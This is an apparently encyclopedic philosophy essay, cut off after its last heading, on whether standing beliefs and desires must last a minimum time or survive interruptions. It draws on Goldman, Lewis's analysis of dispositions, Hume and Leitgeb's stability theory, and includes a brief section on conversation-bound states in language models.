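# Whether a standing belief or desire must last a minimum time or survive interruptions

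## What standing and occurrent states are

In the philosophy of mind, a standing state is a belief, desire or similar state that a person has while it is not active in thought or action. Most adults believe that cats have whiskers, and they still believe it while choosing lunch. When a child asks what the stiff hairs on the cat's face are, the belief comes to mind and is then an occurrent state, meaning one that is currently active. Each continuous stretch of such activity is an episode. Philosophers need the distinction because a person can think of only a few things at once but believes and wants many more.

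The usual examples of standing states last for years, but many beliefs and desires don't last that long. For example, someone might believe for forty seconds that the kettle is on, spend half of that time absorbed in a letter, and then see that the switch is off. While she is reading, she still has the belief, but it plays no part in what she thinks or does. That may be enough to make it a standing belief, or a standing belief may also have to last for some minimum time, or be able to survive a distraction or a night's sleep.

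### Goldman's shopper

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman described a shopper who wants cheese but leaves the supermarket without any. He wanted cheese the whole time, but the want never became active while he was in the shop. On Goldman's theory, a standing want affects what a person does only through an occurrent one, so the shopper's want did not affect what he did. The philosopher William Alston drew much the same distinction between latent and aroused wants.

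Goldman took an occurrent want to be something going on in consciousness. He defined a standing want as a disposition to have such occurrent wants, one that "lasts with the agent for a reasonable length of time". The last clause concerns how long the want lasts, while the rest of the definition concerns what it would lead to. The cheese example does not depend on the last clause, because the man would have made the same trip whether he had wanted cheese for twenty years or had first thought of it in the car park. "Reasonable" is also vague. It might mean the same length of time for all wants, or a length that varies with the want. On the second reading, a want for cheese might need to last only until the shops close.

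### Lasting and surviving

In *The Limits of the Doxastic* ("doxastic" means having to do with belief), Crane and Farkas (2022) describe a standing belief as a state that persists through changes in what a person is aware of, and even when the person is not conscious at all. Their example is the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which they and their readers have had since elementary school and hardly ever bring to mind. They contrast it with judgement, the conscious episode of accepting that something is true, which may take very little time and does not outlast the moment of consciousness. (Judgement in their sense includes calling up an old belief as well as forming a new one.) Crane and Farkas present this as the common way of drawing the distinction. They do not argue that every standing belief, however minor, must pass a test of persistence, though their description is easy to read as setting such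 a test, which would differ from Goldman's.

Two claims need to be kept apart:

- The duration requirement: a state counts as standing only if it lasts at least some minimum time.
- The survival requirement: a state counts as standing only if it lasts, or would last, through interruptions such as inattention or sleep.

A state can meet either requirement and fail the other. A man might keep hold of a fourteen-digit number for an hour by repeating it under his breath, but lose it at the first interruption. His belief about what the number is would meet any minimum up to an hour and fail the survival requirement. The belief about the kettle survived inattention while the letter was being read, but it would fail a minimum of one minute.

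The words "or would last" also affect which beliefs count as standing. Suppose a traveller reads in a timetable that her train leaves at 6.10 and, with the thought still in her mind, looks up and sees 6.25 on the departure board. Her belief ended before anything interrupted it, but it would have lasted through lunch if she had not looked up. On a strict reading of the survival requirement, with only "lasts", her belief was never standing, whereas on the looser reading it may have been standing from the start, however briefly it lasted. Goldman's clause as he wrote it does not allow the looser reading, because it requires the disposition to actually last.

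Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) set the terms for much of this discussion, observed that nobody says of a man that he knew something for two minutes, then stopped, then started again after a breather. He wanted to show that "know" does not work like "run". His example combines a short time with a pause, and it sounds odd mainly because of the pause. "She knew the door code for two minutes and then forgot it" is ordinary English, but people do not take rests from knowing things. The example therefore supports the idea that standing states survive interruptions, but gives little support for a minimum time. It is only evidence about usage, however, and it concerns knowledge rather than belief or desire. Wittgenstein, who counted believing and intending among the dispositions, likewise held that a break in consciousness does not interrupt them.

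### Dispositions and their manifestations

Goldman's definition relies on the idea of a disposition. Something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, and that response is called the disposition's manifestation. Ryle's example was brittle glass, which would fly into pieces if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does.

Beliefs look similar, but with many more stimuli and responses. Alston (1971) made the comparison exact in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. He called a predicate "purely dispositional" if applying it to someone means the same as asserting one or more subjunctive conditionals of the form "if such a situation arose, the person would react in such a way". For "he believes that his boss is coming to dinner", one of the conditionals might be: if he wants to please his boss, and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the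 house, he will buy some. Buying the Scotch would manifest the belief. On a generous view of manifestations that Crane and Farkas describe, consciously thinking that the boss is coming would also manifest it. The conditional also mentions a want and two other pieces of knowledge. This is typical, because a belief disposes a person to do something only in combination with their other beliefs and wants. Alston's definition doesn't specify how long the conditionals must remain true, so anyone who wants a minimum has to add it, as Goldman did.

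Functionalists, the largest school on this question, build on the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on what it is made of. On this view, a belief is a state that evidence typically causes and that typically leads a person to act as if its content were true. A desire is a state that, together with the belief that some action would bring about the thing desired, typically leads to that action.

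Alston criticized Ryle's argument that standing states are dispositions, occurrent states are happenings, and nothing can be both. He separated the analysis of a concept from the nature of the thing it picks out. If "believes" is purely dispositional, calling someone a believer commits the speaker only to conditionals. The state that makes those conditionals true could still involve an ongoing process. A spinning top, for example, is disposed to stay upright when nudged, but only while it spins. A disposition may therefore depend on a process and end when the process does, but it is still a disposition while it lasts.

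There is also some disagreement over whether the distinction is between two conditions of one state or between two kinds of thing. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one belief in two conditions. Eve's belief that birds are cute is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing when it is no longer at the front of her mind. Many who think of beliefs as mental representations accept this picture, with the content stored at one time and activated (brought into working memory, for instance) at another. Crane and Farkas instead describe a lasting state and the brief events in which the person acknowledges what she believes. The choice affects how long a standing belief lasts. In the kettle example, the belief is in mind for twenty seconds and out of mind for twenty. If one belief changes condition, it is standing for only twenty seconds,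 but if the standing state continues during the occurrent episodes, it lasts all forty. Anyone who proposes a minimum duration has to say which figure counts.

On Hume's view, as Crane and Farkas reconstruct it, there is much less to the lasting state. Hume used "belief" mainly for the conscious episode, which he thought a certain feeling distinguishes from mere imagining. Having the belief between episodes seems to mean only that the episode will recur. A belief that never recurs would therefore not count as standing, so the account requires some survival. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain instead tied belief to action. On his test, a man believes that a sovereign is worth twenty shillings if he is ready to accept the coin in exchange for them. Someone can have such a readiness for only an afternoon and never act on it, so Bain's test fits short-lived beliefs better than Hume's account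 does.

A standing belief requires more than a readiness to form that belief. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but almost everyone would deny it at once if asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the belief that he was not as tacit rather than standing, because the person has not stored the answer but can easily derive it from other things she believes. The distinction matters for short-lived states, because a sceptic may suspect that between two episodes the person had only the means to produce the second.

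Crane and Farkas go further and doubt that each belief is a separate standing state. They think a person has one large body of unconscious dispositions, which they call the Worldview, and that "she believes that p" is a simplified model of some part of it, useful for explaining what she does. If they are right, asking how long a belief lasted is partly asking how long a certain description fit the person, which it can start or stop doing gradually. This need not be a problem for beliefs about arithmetic, but it would make an exact minimum of seconds or minutes hard to apply.

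### What makes a state occurrent

If standing states are those that are not occurrent, then an account of standing states must include an account of occurrence. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, complained that philosophers constantly appeal to the distinction between standing and occurrent states but had never explained it in detail. He found two accounts in common use and thought neither adequate.

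On one reading, occurrent states are conscious states. This fits Goldman's wants and Crane and Farkas's judgements, but it is harder to apply to a driver who is deep in conversation and slows down for a speed camera she knows is round the bend. Her belief about the camera guides her action, though she never consciously thinks of it. If occurrent means conscious, her belief is standing even while it guides what she does, so the distinction between standing and occurrent states no longer matches the distinction between an idle want for cheese and a want that moves someone to act.

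On the other common account, non-occurrent states are dispositions and occurrent states are their manifestations. Alston's argument gives one reason to hesitate over this account, because if a disposition can itself involve something going on, the fact that a state is dispositional does not show that it is inactive.

Bartlett himself proposes that occurrent states are active states, where the activity is internal to the state. On his view, an occurrent state is a process distinguished by a marked fluctuation in its neural properties. *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017) argues that this creates difficulties for functionalism. A functional state, as philosophers usually conceive of it, cannot be a process, because a causal role is an abstract pattern of what would cause what, and nothing in such a pattern unfolds over time. Bartlett concludes that functionalists can solve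 the problem only if they stop identifying mental states by purely abstract causal roles.

On another view, a state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, which means that it is now interacting causally with other mental states or with the lower-level systems that carry input and output. This makes the driver's belief about the camera occurrent, as it seems it should be. Defenders of the view claim that it has two advantages over Bartlett's. It lets functionalists keep their method, since they need only distinguish the role a state is fit to play from the role it is now playing. It also makes the distinction between standing and occurrent states matter for psychology, because it separates what a mind is doing from what it is made up of. If a state's neural basis is fluctuating while the state affects nothing else, Bartlett would have to call the state occurrent, whereas on the engagement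 view it is standing.

| Account | An occurrent state is one that | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | is conscious | no minimum |
| Internal activity (Bartlett) | is itself a process | the process takes some time to unfold; no minimum for a standing state |
| Functional engagement | is interacting with other states, input or output | the interaction takes some time; no minimum for a standing state |

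If time plays any role in these accounts, it is only in what makes a state occurrent. Each account defines a standing state as one that lacks the relevant feature, and a state can lack a feature for a second or for a decade. So none of the accounts implies a minimum duration, and anyone who wants to require one needs a separate reason (Bartlett rejects Goldman's clause). The accounts do imply survival in a very weak sense, because a state that is standing now exists without being conscious, active or engaged, but a moment's inattention is enough to establish that. None of the three accounts requires a standing state to survive sleep, which is a much harder test.

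### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by computing, piece by piece, how the text supplied to it might continue. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conversation is an exchange between a user and a model, and it normally contains many episodes. As long as the conversation fits in the window, the model can compute each reply from all of it. An agent session is a single run in which a model works on a task with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, possibly with pauses and over several context windows. Older writers on belief mostly thought that a thermostat or a chess computer had beliefs only in a borrowed sense, or only on a very undemanding dispositional view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that large language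 models challenge this assumption, because systems that can represent things in sufficiently complex ways might count as believers on a wider range of theories. For example, a user might mention early in a conversation that she is allergic to nuts. Forty messages later she asks for a recipe, and the model leaves out the almonds. The state behind that omission had no evident part in the messages in between, and it may be gone ten minutes later, when she starts a new conversation. It is a conversation-bound state, meaning that it depends on the text of one conversation and does not carry over into others. If standing states must last for days or outlive the exchange in which they arose, this state does not qualify, however much it resembles a belief in other respects. Its short life does not disqualify it if a standing state only has to be present while it is idle.

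## Whether a standing state must last for a minimum time

The best reason for accepting Goldman's clause, that a standing want must last for a reasonable length of time, is that standing states explain actions spread over time. Suppose a woman asks for leave in March, saves money through April and May, and packs a suitcase in June. Her wanting to see Lisbon explains each of these actions and why they fit together. If she had wanted to see Lisbon only for an instant in March, the want could not explain the saving or the packing, and it might have gone too soon to explain even the request for leave. Beliefs also explain and connect actions, sometimes over much longer periods. Price (1969), in *The Dispositional Analysis*, a lecture from his book *Belief*, mentions a man called Archibald who became a Marxist as a schoolboy and still is one forty years later. A biographer could use Archibald's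 Marxist beliefs to connect how he voted at twenty-five with what he read at fifty. A state that lasts only an instant can't connect actions in this way, so it may seem pointless to count it as standing.

The argument does not establish a general minimum duration. A want must last from March to June to explain actions in both months, but a belief that lasts two seconds can explain what someone does in that time. Price describes a motorist who believes that there is a pool of water on the road ahead, and a second or two later realises that it was a mirage. If he lifts his foot from the accelerator before then, the belief explains why.

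Goldman's shopper also had a standing want for cheese that explained nothing he did in the shop, so it is hard to see why a very short want should be excluded for explaining nothing. Goldman could reply that the shopper's want would have led him to the cheese counter if it had become active, whereas a want that lasted only an instant wouldn't have had time to affect what he did. That reply is about what a state would do, which is a question about dispositions.

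### Bartlett's reply and the short-lived glass

Bartlett rejects Goldman's clause in a footnote. He grants that standing states usually last longer than occurrent ones, but he thinks this difference is contingent and not part of what makes a state standing. Someone may form a belief and immediately learn something that takes away her reason for holding it, so that the belief ends almost as soon as it begins. Terror can last for hours, even though it is an occurrent state.

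Only the example of the defeater counts against Goldman. The example of terror shows that a state can last a long time without being standing, but Goldman never said that lasting was enough to make a state standing. Goldman could still deny that the belief in the defeater example was a standing one, because it ended so soon. Bartlett's reply therefore needs support beyond these examples, and the theory of dispositions provides it.

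Suppose a machine makes a drinking glass and vaporises it less than a second later, before anything touches it. The glass is fragile for as long as it exists, because it would break just as an ordinary glass would if someone struck it.

Price points out that dispositions have beginnings and ends. He thinks people overlook this because they assume that a thing's dispositions last as long as the thing does. A plum is good to eat for a few days and a piece of toast for an hour at most. Sealing wax is sticky while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards, whether or not anyone uses it to seal a letter. So Price includes a period in the conditionals that describe a disposition: if the thing were in certain circumstances between t1 and t2, a certain event would occur in it. He sets no minimum length for this period. Price also applies the point to belief. One of his examples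 is the motorist, and another is his own belief, on getting up one morning, that it was Thursday, which lasted until he looked at the newspaper at breakfast.

It may be hard to find out that someone held a belief for only a second or two. According to Price, to say that someone believes something is to put forward an inductive hypothesis about that person over a limited period, and a very short period leaves little time to collect evidence. But this is only a difficulty in knowing whether the person held the belief, and there is often some evidence. In his next lecture, *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price observes that a person's surprise when a proposition turns out to be false is about the strongest evidence that he believed it until then. If the motorist is surprised when the water disappears, his surprise is evidence of a belief that had only just begun.

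Alston accepted that, in one sense of "occurrence", a state can be an occurrence simply because it is brief. A flash of light is an occurrence in this sense even if it stays steady while it lasts. He argued that a disposition can be one too. A tennis player's attention to his stroke may consist entirely of readiness to respond in certain ways, and it may end very quickly. "He is attending to his stroke" would be true in the same sense if he went on attending for a long time, so the concept includes no condition on length. The one-second belief may therefore be an occurrence in this sense and still be a disposition.

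The comparison with a glass may be misleading in one respect. A glass breaks almost as soon as someone strikes it, but a belief might not last long enough to produce an effect. Whether the person has the disposition at all in that case depends on what it is to have a disposition.

### Two analyses of dispositions

The traditional account is the simple conditional analysis:

> x is disposed at t to respond to s with r if and only if x would respond with r if s happened to x at t.

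Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it. The counterexamples are dispositions that would vanish if tested, which Lewis calls finkish. In one of his examples, a sorcerer watches over a glass and is resolved that, as soon as anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it unbreakable. The glass is fragile, because it is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile. But it would not break if someone struck it.

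Lewis considers an objection about timing. If the fragility lasts even briefly after the blow, the glass should break. If the fragility vanishes at the moment of the blow, the example relies on a kind of instantaneous causation not found in the ordinary world. Lewis answers that many dispositions take time to work. The stimulus starts a process, such as the build-up of tiny cracks or of a neurotransmitter, and the response comes only when the process is complete. If the disposition disappears partway through, the process stops and there is no response. A short-lived belief could likewise disappear before the process is complete, even without a sorcerer to remove it.

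Lewis replaces the simple analysis with a longer one. In slightly simplified wording, it is:

> x is disposed at t to respond to s with r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t and there is some later time t′ such that, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the thing or person with the disposition.
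- t is the time at which x has the disposition, and also the time at which the stimulus would arrive.
- s is the stimulus, such as a blow, and r is the response, such as breaking.
- B is the causal basis, the property of x that would combine with s to bring about r. In a glass it might be a certain crystalline structure. B must be intrinsic, which means that x has it because of what x itself is like and not because of its surroundings.
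- t′ is a time by which B would have done its part in causing r.
- An x-complete cause of r includes every intrinsic property of x that helps to cause r, though it may leave out things outside x. This condition excludes a glass that has only part of what it needs in order to break and would gain the rest on being struck.

The analysis requires x to have B at t, but x need not actually keep B until t′, because keeping B is in the "if" part of the conditional, alongside the stimulus. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and likewise even if it does not keep B. Lewis asks readers to suppose that B lasts as long as the response takes, even where B would in fact disappear. He allows that this may be far-fetched, but a conditional can be true even when its "if" part is far-fetched.

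### A belief that lasts 50 milliseconds

The two analyses give different answers about very brief beliefs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Rosa glances at an airport screen and comes to believe that her flight leaves from gate 12. She already knows that gate 12 is to the left. If a friend asked which way to go, she would need 300 milliseconds to infer from these two beliefs that they should turn left, and she would have to remember the gate number throughout. But her memory of it will last only another 50 milliseconds, whether or not anyone asks.

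On the simple analysis, Rosa is not disposed to infer that they should turn left, because if her friend asked now, she would lose the memory one-sixth of the way through the inference and would not reach the conclusion.

On Lewis's analysis, Rosa is disposed to infer that they should turn left. Let B be her memory of the gate number together with everything else in her that the inference uses, including her knowledge of where gate 12 is. (The memory alone would not be an x-complete cause.) Let t′ be 300 milliseconds after the question. If the friend asked and Rosa kept B until t′, the question and B would together cause her to conclude that they should turn left. She has B now, so she has the disposition now.

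The result depends on how long the basis lasts. Suppose again that the question doesn't affect when the basis vanishes. On the simple analysis, Rosa then has the disposition only when the basis has at least 300 milliseconds left.

| How long the basis lasts | When Rosa has the disposition on the simple analysis | When she has it on Lewis's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | never | for all 50 milliseconds |
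| 400 milliseconds | for the first 100 milliseconds | for all 400 milliseconds |
| 2,000 milliseconds | for the first 1,700 milliseconds | for all 2,000 milliseconds |

Lewis's analysis sets no minimum, since having the basis at the time in question is enough. The simple analysis sets a minimum equal to the time the response takes, which is 300 milliseconds for this disposition and differs for others. Oddly, it also implies that even a belief held for forty years would lose this kind of disposition 300 milliseconds before its basis disappeared.

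The minimum set by the simple analysis differs from the one Goldman wanted. His clause concerns how long a state actually lasts, whereas the simple analysis concerns what would happen if the stimulus came. Suppose a question would make Rosa repeat the gate number to herself, and this would keep the memory in place for a full second, so that she would answer correctly. On the simple analysis she has the disposition, even if nobody asks and the memory is gone after 50 milliseconds. Conversely, a man might hold a belief for thirty years that would vanish the moment anyone asked him about it, and on the simple analysis he was never disposed to answer from it.

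Most philosophers no longer accept the simple analysis. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* calls its falsity a widely shared view, and cites both finkish and masked dispositions. When a disposition is masked, its basis remains but something blocks the response, as an antidote blocks a poison. Choi defends the simple analysis in *The Simple vs. Reformed Conditional Analysis of Dispositions* (2006). He argues that Lewis himself has to specify the stimulus and response carefully for each disposition, and that the same care protects the simple analysis from Martin's cases. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi's defence fails.

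This dispute probably matters little for the question of duration. If Choi's method works, a defender of the simple analysis could take the stimulus in Rosa's case to be a question that arrives while her memory stays in place. The simple analysis would then imply, as Lewis's does, that she has the disposition. If the method doesn't work, the simple analysis is false and so can't support a minimum time.

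The case is harder for Lewis if the laws of nature prevent any memory of Rosa's kind from lasting 300 milliseconds. She could then never complete the inference, and it may seem empty to say that she is disposed to. Jenkins and Nolan argue in *Disposition Impossible* (2012) that a thing can have a disposition it could never manifest. If they are right, the impossibility doesn't by itself count against Rosa's having the disposition. But Lewis's analysis depends on what would happen if B lasted longer than the laws of nature allow, which is much less clear. The case against a minimum is therefore most secure for states that could have lasted longer but didn't. Bartlett's example is of this kind, because the new belief would have continued without the defeater.

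### Slow dispositions, stability and arbitrary thresholds

Rosa's example involves a single disposition, but a belief involves many. Alston thought the number was unlimited, because a belief can produce different actions when combined with different desires and other beliefs. Some of these dispositions also manifest over a much longer time than an inference takes. Price calls belief a "multiform disposition", and one of his examples is a passenger who shows that he believes they are on the right road by leaving his map unopened for twenty minutes. Someone might object that a state lasting a second can't include a disposition like that, and so can't be a belief.

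The objection depends on the simple analysis, because on Lewis's analysis both the slow and the quick dispositions are present as soon as their bases are. Even on the simple analysis, requiring every disposition that goes with a belief would be too strict. Some beliefs would then have to last at least twenty minutes, and Price's motorist would have failed to believe that there was water on the road merely because he found out so quickly that there wasn't.

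It is more plausible to require enough of the dispositions. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes a view of this kind held by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which having a belief means fitting a certain pattern of dispositions, and a person can fit it to a greater or lesser extent. Combined with this view, the simple analysis implies that very short beliefs are partial. Rosa would have the quick dispositions but lack the slow ones. The quick ones would include the disposition to begin the inference, since, as Lewis points out, the disposition to begin a process need not be finkish when the disposition to complete it is. The longer the basis of her belief was going to last, the more complete the belief would be, and there would be no single point at which it became a belief.

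The objector might instead mean the disposition to give the same answer later. People normally expect someone who believes her flight leaves from gate 12 to still say so if asked in an hour. That would be a prompt response to a later question, so it has nothing to do with how slowly beliefs work. Neither analysis requires it for having a disposition now, since both are about a stimulus that arrives now. Anyone who does require it is requiring the belief to last, or at least to be able to last, and still has to explain why.

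Bartlett's account implies that a standing state must last for some time, but not for any particular minimum. If marked neural fluctuation makes a state occurrent, then a standing state is one whose neural properties stay relatively stable, and nothing can be stable without existing for some time. Similarly, a parked car is at rest at noon because its position doesn't change over some interval around noon, whether that interval is a hundredth of a second or an hour.

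But neural fluctuations take time. If a marked fluctuation took 100 milliseconds, a state that lasted only 20 milliseconds would have no time to fluctuate, and it would be unclear whether to call it stable. Bartlett could say that the state was standing because no fluctuation occurred, or that it was neither standing nor occurrent. The second answer would set a minimum duration, but in this example it would be only 100 milliseconds, which is far too short for Goldman's purpose.

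Alston's discussion suggests another very small minimum. He first says that a dispositional state must be static, but then allows its basis to be a cycle so rapid that it makes no difference when in the cycle the stimulus arrives. In his example, the cycle takes 1/10,000 of a second and the reaction takes 1/10 of a second, so a thousand cycles would fit into one reaction. He did not know whether there were any real examples. If there are, the basis may not be in place until one full cycle has run. But that would be a condition on having the disposition at all, and would apply equally to a disposition now at work.

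The common complaint that any particular minimum duration would be arbitrary is weak on its own. It is hard to find a reason for choosing ten seconds over nine, but there is also no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and some men are still clearly bald. Goldman could say that "reasonable length of time" likewise has clear cases but no exact cutoff.

The comparison with baldness suggests a better objection. Baldness depends on how much hair a man has, so he becomes less bald as he gains hair, but a state doesn't become more of a belief as it gets older. Archibald's forty-year-old Marxism is not more of a belief than Price's belief that it was Thursday, although it may be more important to him and harder to give up. When a belief passes its tenth second, nothing about it has to change except its age. Anyone who proposes a minimum, sharp or vague, needs to say what is different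 about the believer after that point.

### A person who exists for two seconds

Suppose a freak accident produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of Rosa at noon and destroys it two seconds later. Lewis holds that exact intrinsic duplicates are disposed alike if they are subject to the same laws of nature, which is also why he counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile. So for two seconds the copy has the same dispositions as Rosa, such as those to answer questions about the capital of France and the way to the gate, though nearly all of them are idle.

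Someone might deny that the copy has standing beliefs either because she has no past or because she does not last long enough. She never went to school or read the screen, and on theories that tie what a belief is about to its causal history, she may have no beliefs about France at all. To separate the two reasons, suppose that the accident also produces a second exact copy of Rosa at noon, who lives for forty years. At one second past noon neither copy has the right history, so a demand for history excludes them both. A demand that a belief last at least a minute excludes only the copy that is about to be destroyed. Unlike the second copy's beliefs, Rosa's own 50-millisecond belief about the gate was acquired in the normal way, by reading a screen, but did not last.

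At one second past noon, the two copies are exactly alike. If the minimum applies to the whole life of a belief, whether each copy has standing beliefs at that moment depends on what happens to her later. If we instead count only the time a belief has lasted so far, the long-lived copy would have no standing beliefs until a minute past noon, when she would acquire thousands without changing in any other way. Likewise, an ordinary person who learned that the back door was locked and then turned to her book would have no standing belief about the door for the first minute, even if she would have gone round to the front at once on hearing the bell.

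Not everyone accepts that dispositions are intrinsic. A city's vulnerability to attack, for example, seems to depend partly on which armies are nearby. But it depends on where the armies are now, and a city that an earthquake will destroy tomorrow is no less vulnerable to attack today. So a philosopher could reject Lewis's principle about duplicates and still have no reason to require that a standing state last for a minimum time.

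Goldman could accept all of this and keep his clause as a matter of definition. Some words apply to a thing partly because of facts outside it. A chair is an heirloom because of who has owned it, and an exact copy would not be one. If "standing" worked like "heirloom", the copy that exists for two seconds could have the dispositions of a believer without having standing beliefs. The clause would then concern how long a disposition lasted, and we would need a separate word for a belief that someone has, however briefly, while it is not active.

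## Whether a standing state must be hard to dislodge

A philosopher who gives up Goldman's clause might still think Goldman was close to the truth. On this view, a standing state differs from a passing fancy because it is firm, meaning that new evidence, changes of mood and other pressures can't easily dislodge it. Firm states usually last longer than weak ones, which would explain why a minimum time seemed attractive.

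### Settled states and passing conditions

Aristotle distinguishes a settled state (*hexis*) from a passing condition (*diathesis*) in chapter 8 of his *Categories*. Knowledge and virtues such as justice are settled states. Even someone who knows a subject only moderately well keeps that knowledge unless illness or some other upheaval takes it away. Heat, cold, health and disease are passing conditions, because a person can quickly go from one to its opposite.

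English translations of Aristotle's terms can mislead a modern reader. An older translation of the *Categories*, in the Internet Classics Archive, renders *hexis* as "habit" and *diathesis* as "disposition", so a disposition is a condition that changes easily. Philosophers now use "disposition" for a property like fragility, which a glass may have for a second or for centuries. A reader who gives the word its modern meaning will take Aristotle to hold that fragility is fleeting, or that knowledge is not a disposition. He actually holds that everyone in a settled state is also disposed in some way, though not everyone disposed in some way is in a settled state. Later translators often avoid this problem by writing "state" and "condition".

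Aristotle describes settled states as both more lasting and more firmly established, and he doesn't discuss states that have only one of these features. He does suggest that a condition that lasts long enough can become almost impossible to dislodge, and that perhaps we should then call it a settled state. Time matters here because it makes the condition hard to dislodge, so a condition that was just as hard to dislodge from the start would seem to count as a settled state just as much.

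Aristotle also says that people who don't retain what they learn lack the settled state but are still better or worse disposed towards knowledge. Suppose a student learns the dates of the French kings on Monday and will have forgotten them by Thursday. At breakfast on Tuesday she isn't thinking about the dates, but she could still tell anyone who asked that Louis XIV died in 1715. Aristotle would deny that she has settled knowledge of the date, but he would agree that she is disposed towards it. Her state is standing rather than occurrent, because she has it while she isn't using it. Aristotle's distinction therefore seems to divide standing states into settled and passing ones. It would yield a firmness requirement only with the further claim that passing states don't count as standing.

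### Steadiness in Hume

Hume gives a reason for thinking that belief requires some firmness. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observes that we can combine and vary our ideas in a hundred ways, but that until something "fixes" one arrangement, "we have in reality no opinion". Suppose a man trying to remember the day of his dental appointment thinks it is Tuesday, then pictures Wednesday and thinks it is Wednesday, then hears "Tuesday" on the radio and switches back. It would be odd to say he had three short beliefs, because he has no opinion about the day. Crane and Farkas take Hume to be describing the start of a standing state when he writes that belief "infixes" ideas in the mind.

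For Hume, an idea can stay with someone for life without ever being a belief. Constant repetition had made the names of Mars, Jupiter and Venus as familiar as the opinions people pick up from their education, but he points out that neither the poets nor their readers believed the stories about these gods.

According to Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, Hume explains belief by its steadiness, a form of stability. In an earlier book, Loeb had described beliefs as "steady dispositions to display characteristic manifestations". A review of that book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise*, points out that this description appears to conflict with Hume's own definition of belief as a lively idea related to a present impression. Loeb answers that lively ideas are the manifestations of the steady dispositions.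 If he is right, the standing state matters much more in Hume than Crane and Farkas suggest.

The review also discusses a case in which steadiness is harder to assess. Hume describes a man hanging over a precipice in an iron cage, who has good evidence that he is safe but can't help being afraid when he looks down. Loeb sees a conflict between two generalisations, one about precipices and one about well-fastened chains, while the reviewer thinks that fear unsettles the man's belief that he is safe. On the reviewer's account, the man might calmly refute an argument that the chain was weak and then lose his conviction on looking at the drop. Anyone who requires standing states to be firm therefore has to say which pressures, such as argument or fear, they must withstand.

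How hard a state is to dislodge also depends on how much reflection it is tested against. Hume thought intense philosophical reflection unsettles almost everything we believe. In discussing when beliefs are justified, Loeb contrasts a "peak" standard, which tests all of a person's beliefs by the most intense reflection she ever engages in, with a "temporal" one, which tests a belief by how stable her beliefs are during the period it belongs to. He now prefers temporal standards to the peak standard. Applied to standing states, the peak standard would absurdly imply that a philosopher who doubted everything for an hour each Friday had no standing belief on Sunday that her oven was on.

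### Stable probabilities

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has turned Loeb's reading of Hume into a mathematical theory. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that a person can rationally believe a proposition if and only if she can rationally have a degree of belief in it that is both high and stable. He treats degrees of belief as probabilities. In slightly simplified wording, the definition of stability in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* is:

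> X is stable for a threshold r if and only if P(X | Y) > r for every proposition Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero.

Here P(X | Y), the probability of X given Y, is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of Y. The threshold is at least one half and less than one.

For example, suppose Nadia has lost her keys. She thinks the probability that they are at the office is 0.45, at the gym 0.35 and on the bus 0.20, and the threshold is one half. The proposition that they are at the office fails immediately, because 0.45 is below the threshold. The proposition that they are at the office or the gym starts at 0.80, and the following table shows what its probability would be given each piece of evidence compatible with it.

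| What Nadia might learn | Probability that the keys are at the office or the gym |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 |
| They are not at the gym | 0.45/0.65, about 0.69 |
| They are not at the office | 0.35/0.55, about 0.64 |
| They are not on the bus, or which of the two places they are in | 1 |

The lowest figure is 0.64, so the proposition is stable, though it wouldn't be if the threshold were two thirds. A proposition can start with a high probability and still be unstable. The probability that the keys are at the office or on the bus starts at 0.65, but it would fall to 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36, if Nadia learned that they weren't at the office.

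Leitgeb's theory lies between two simpler ones. The weaker one requires only that a belief's probability be above the threshold given what Nadia is already certain of. "At the office or on the bus" would pass, but Leitgeb thinks such beliefs are generally not stable enough. The stronger one requires the probability to stay above the threshold given any evidence with a probability above zero, including the discovery of the keys on the bus. Only certainties would pass, and he thinks this demands too much stability. His own theory requires the probability to stay above the threshold given anything the person's beliefs leave open as possible.

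All the probabilities in the table are Nadia's at one moment. The 0.64 is the probability she now gives the proposition supposing the keys aren't at the office, and she need never learn whether they are. Leitgeb's thesis also relates a person's beliefs at a time to her probabilities at that time. Nadia's belief could therefore be stable at noon and gone a second later, so firmness in this sense requires no minimum duration.

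As a test for standing states, the theory has two drawbacks. It concerns what a perfectly rational agent believes, and people have standing beliefs that such an agent would not have. Leitgeb also accepts that it makes rational belief depend strongly on context. For instance, Nadia might start thinking of the gym as seven lockers, each with a 0.05 probability of holding her keys. If she then learned that the keys are either in locker 3 or on the bus, they could still be at the office or the gym, but the probability of this would fall to 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. So once she thinks about the lockers, the proposition that her keys are at the office or the gym is no longer stable, even though its probability is still 0.80 before she learns anything new. It would be strange if thinking about lockers could stop her from having a standing belief about where her keys are.

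Some critics reject Leitgeb's theory even as an account of rational belief. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high credence (degree of belief). *Pluralism about Belief States* (2015) questions whether beliefs have to play the roles Leitgeb gives them.

### Firm or weak, long or short

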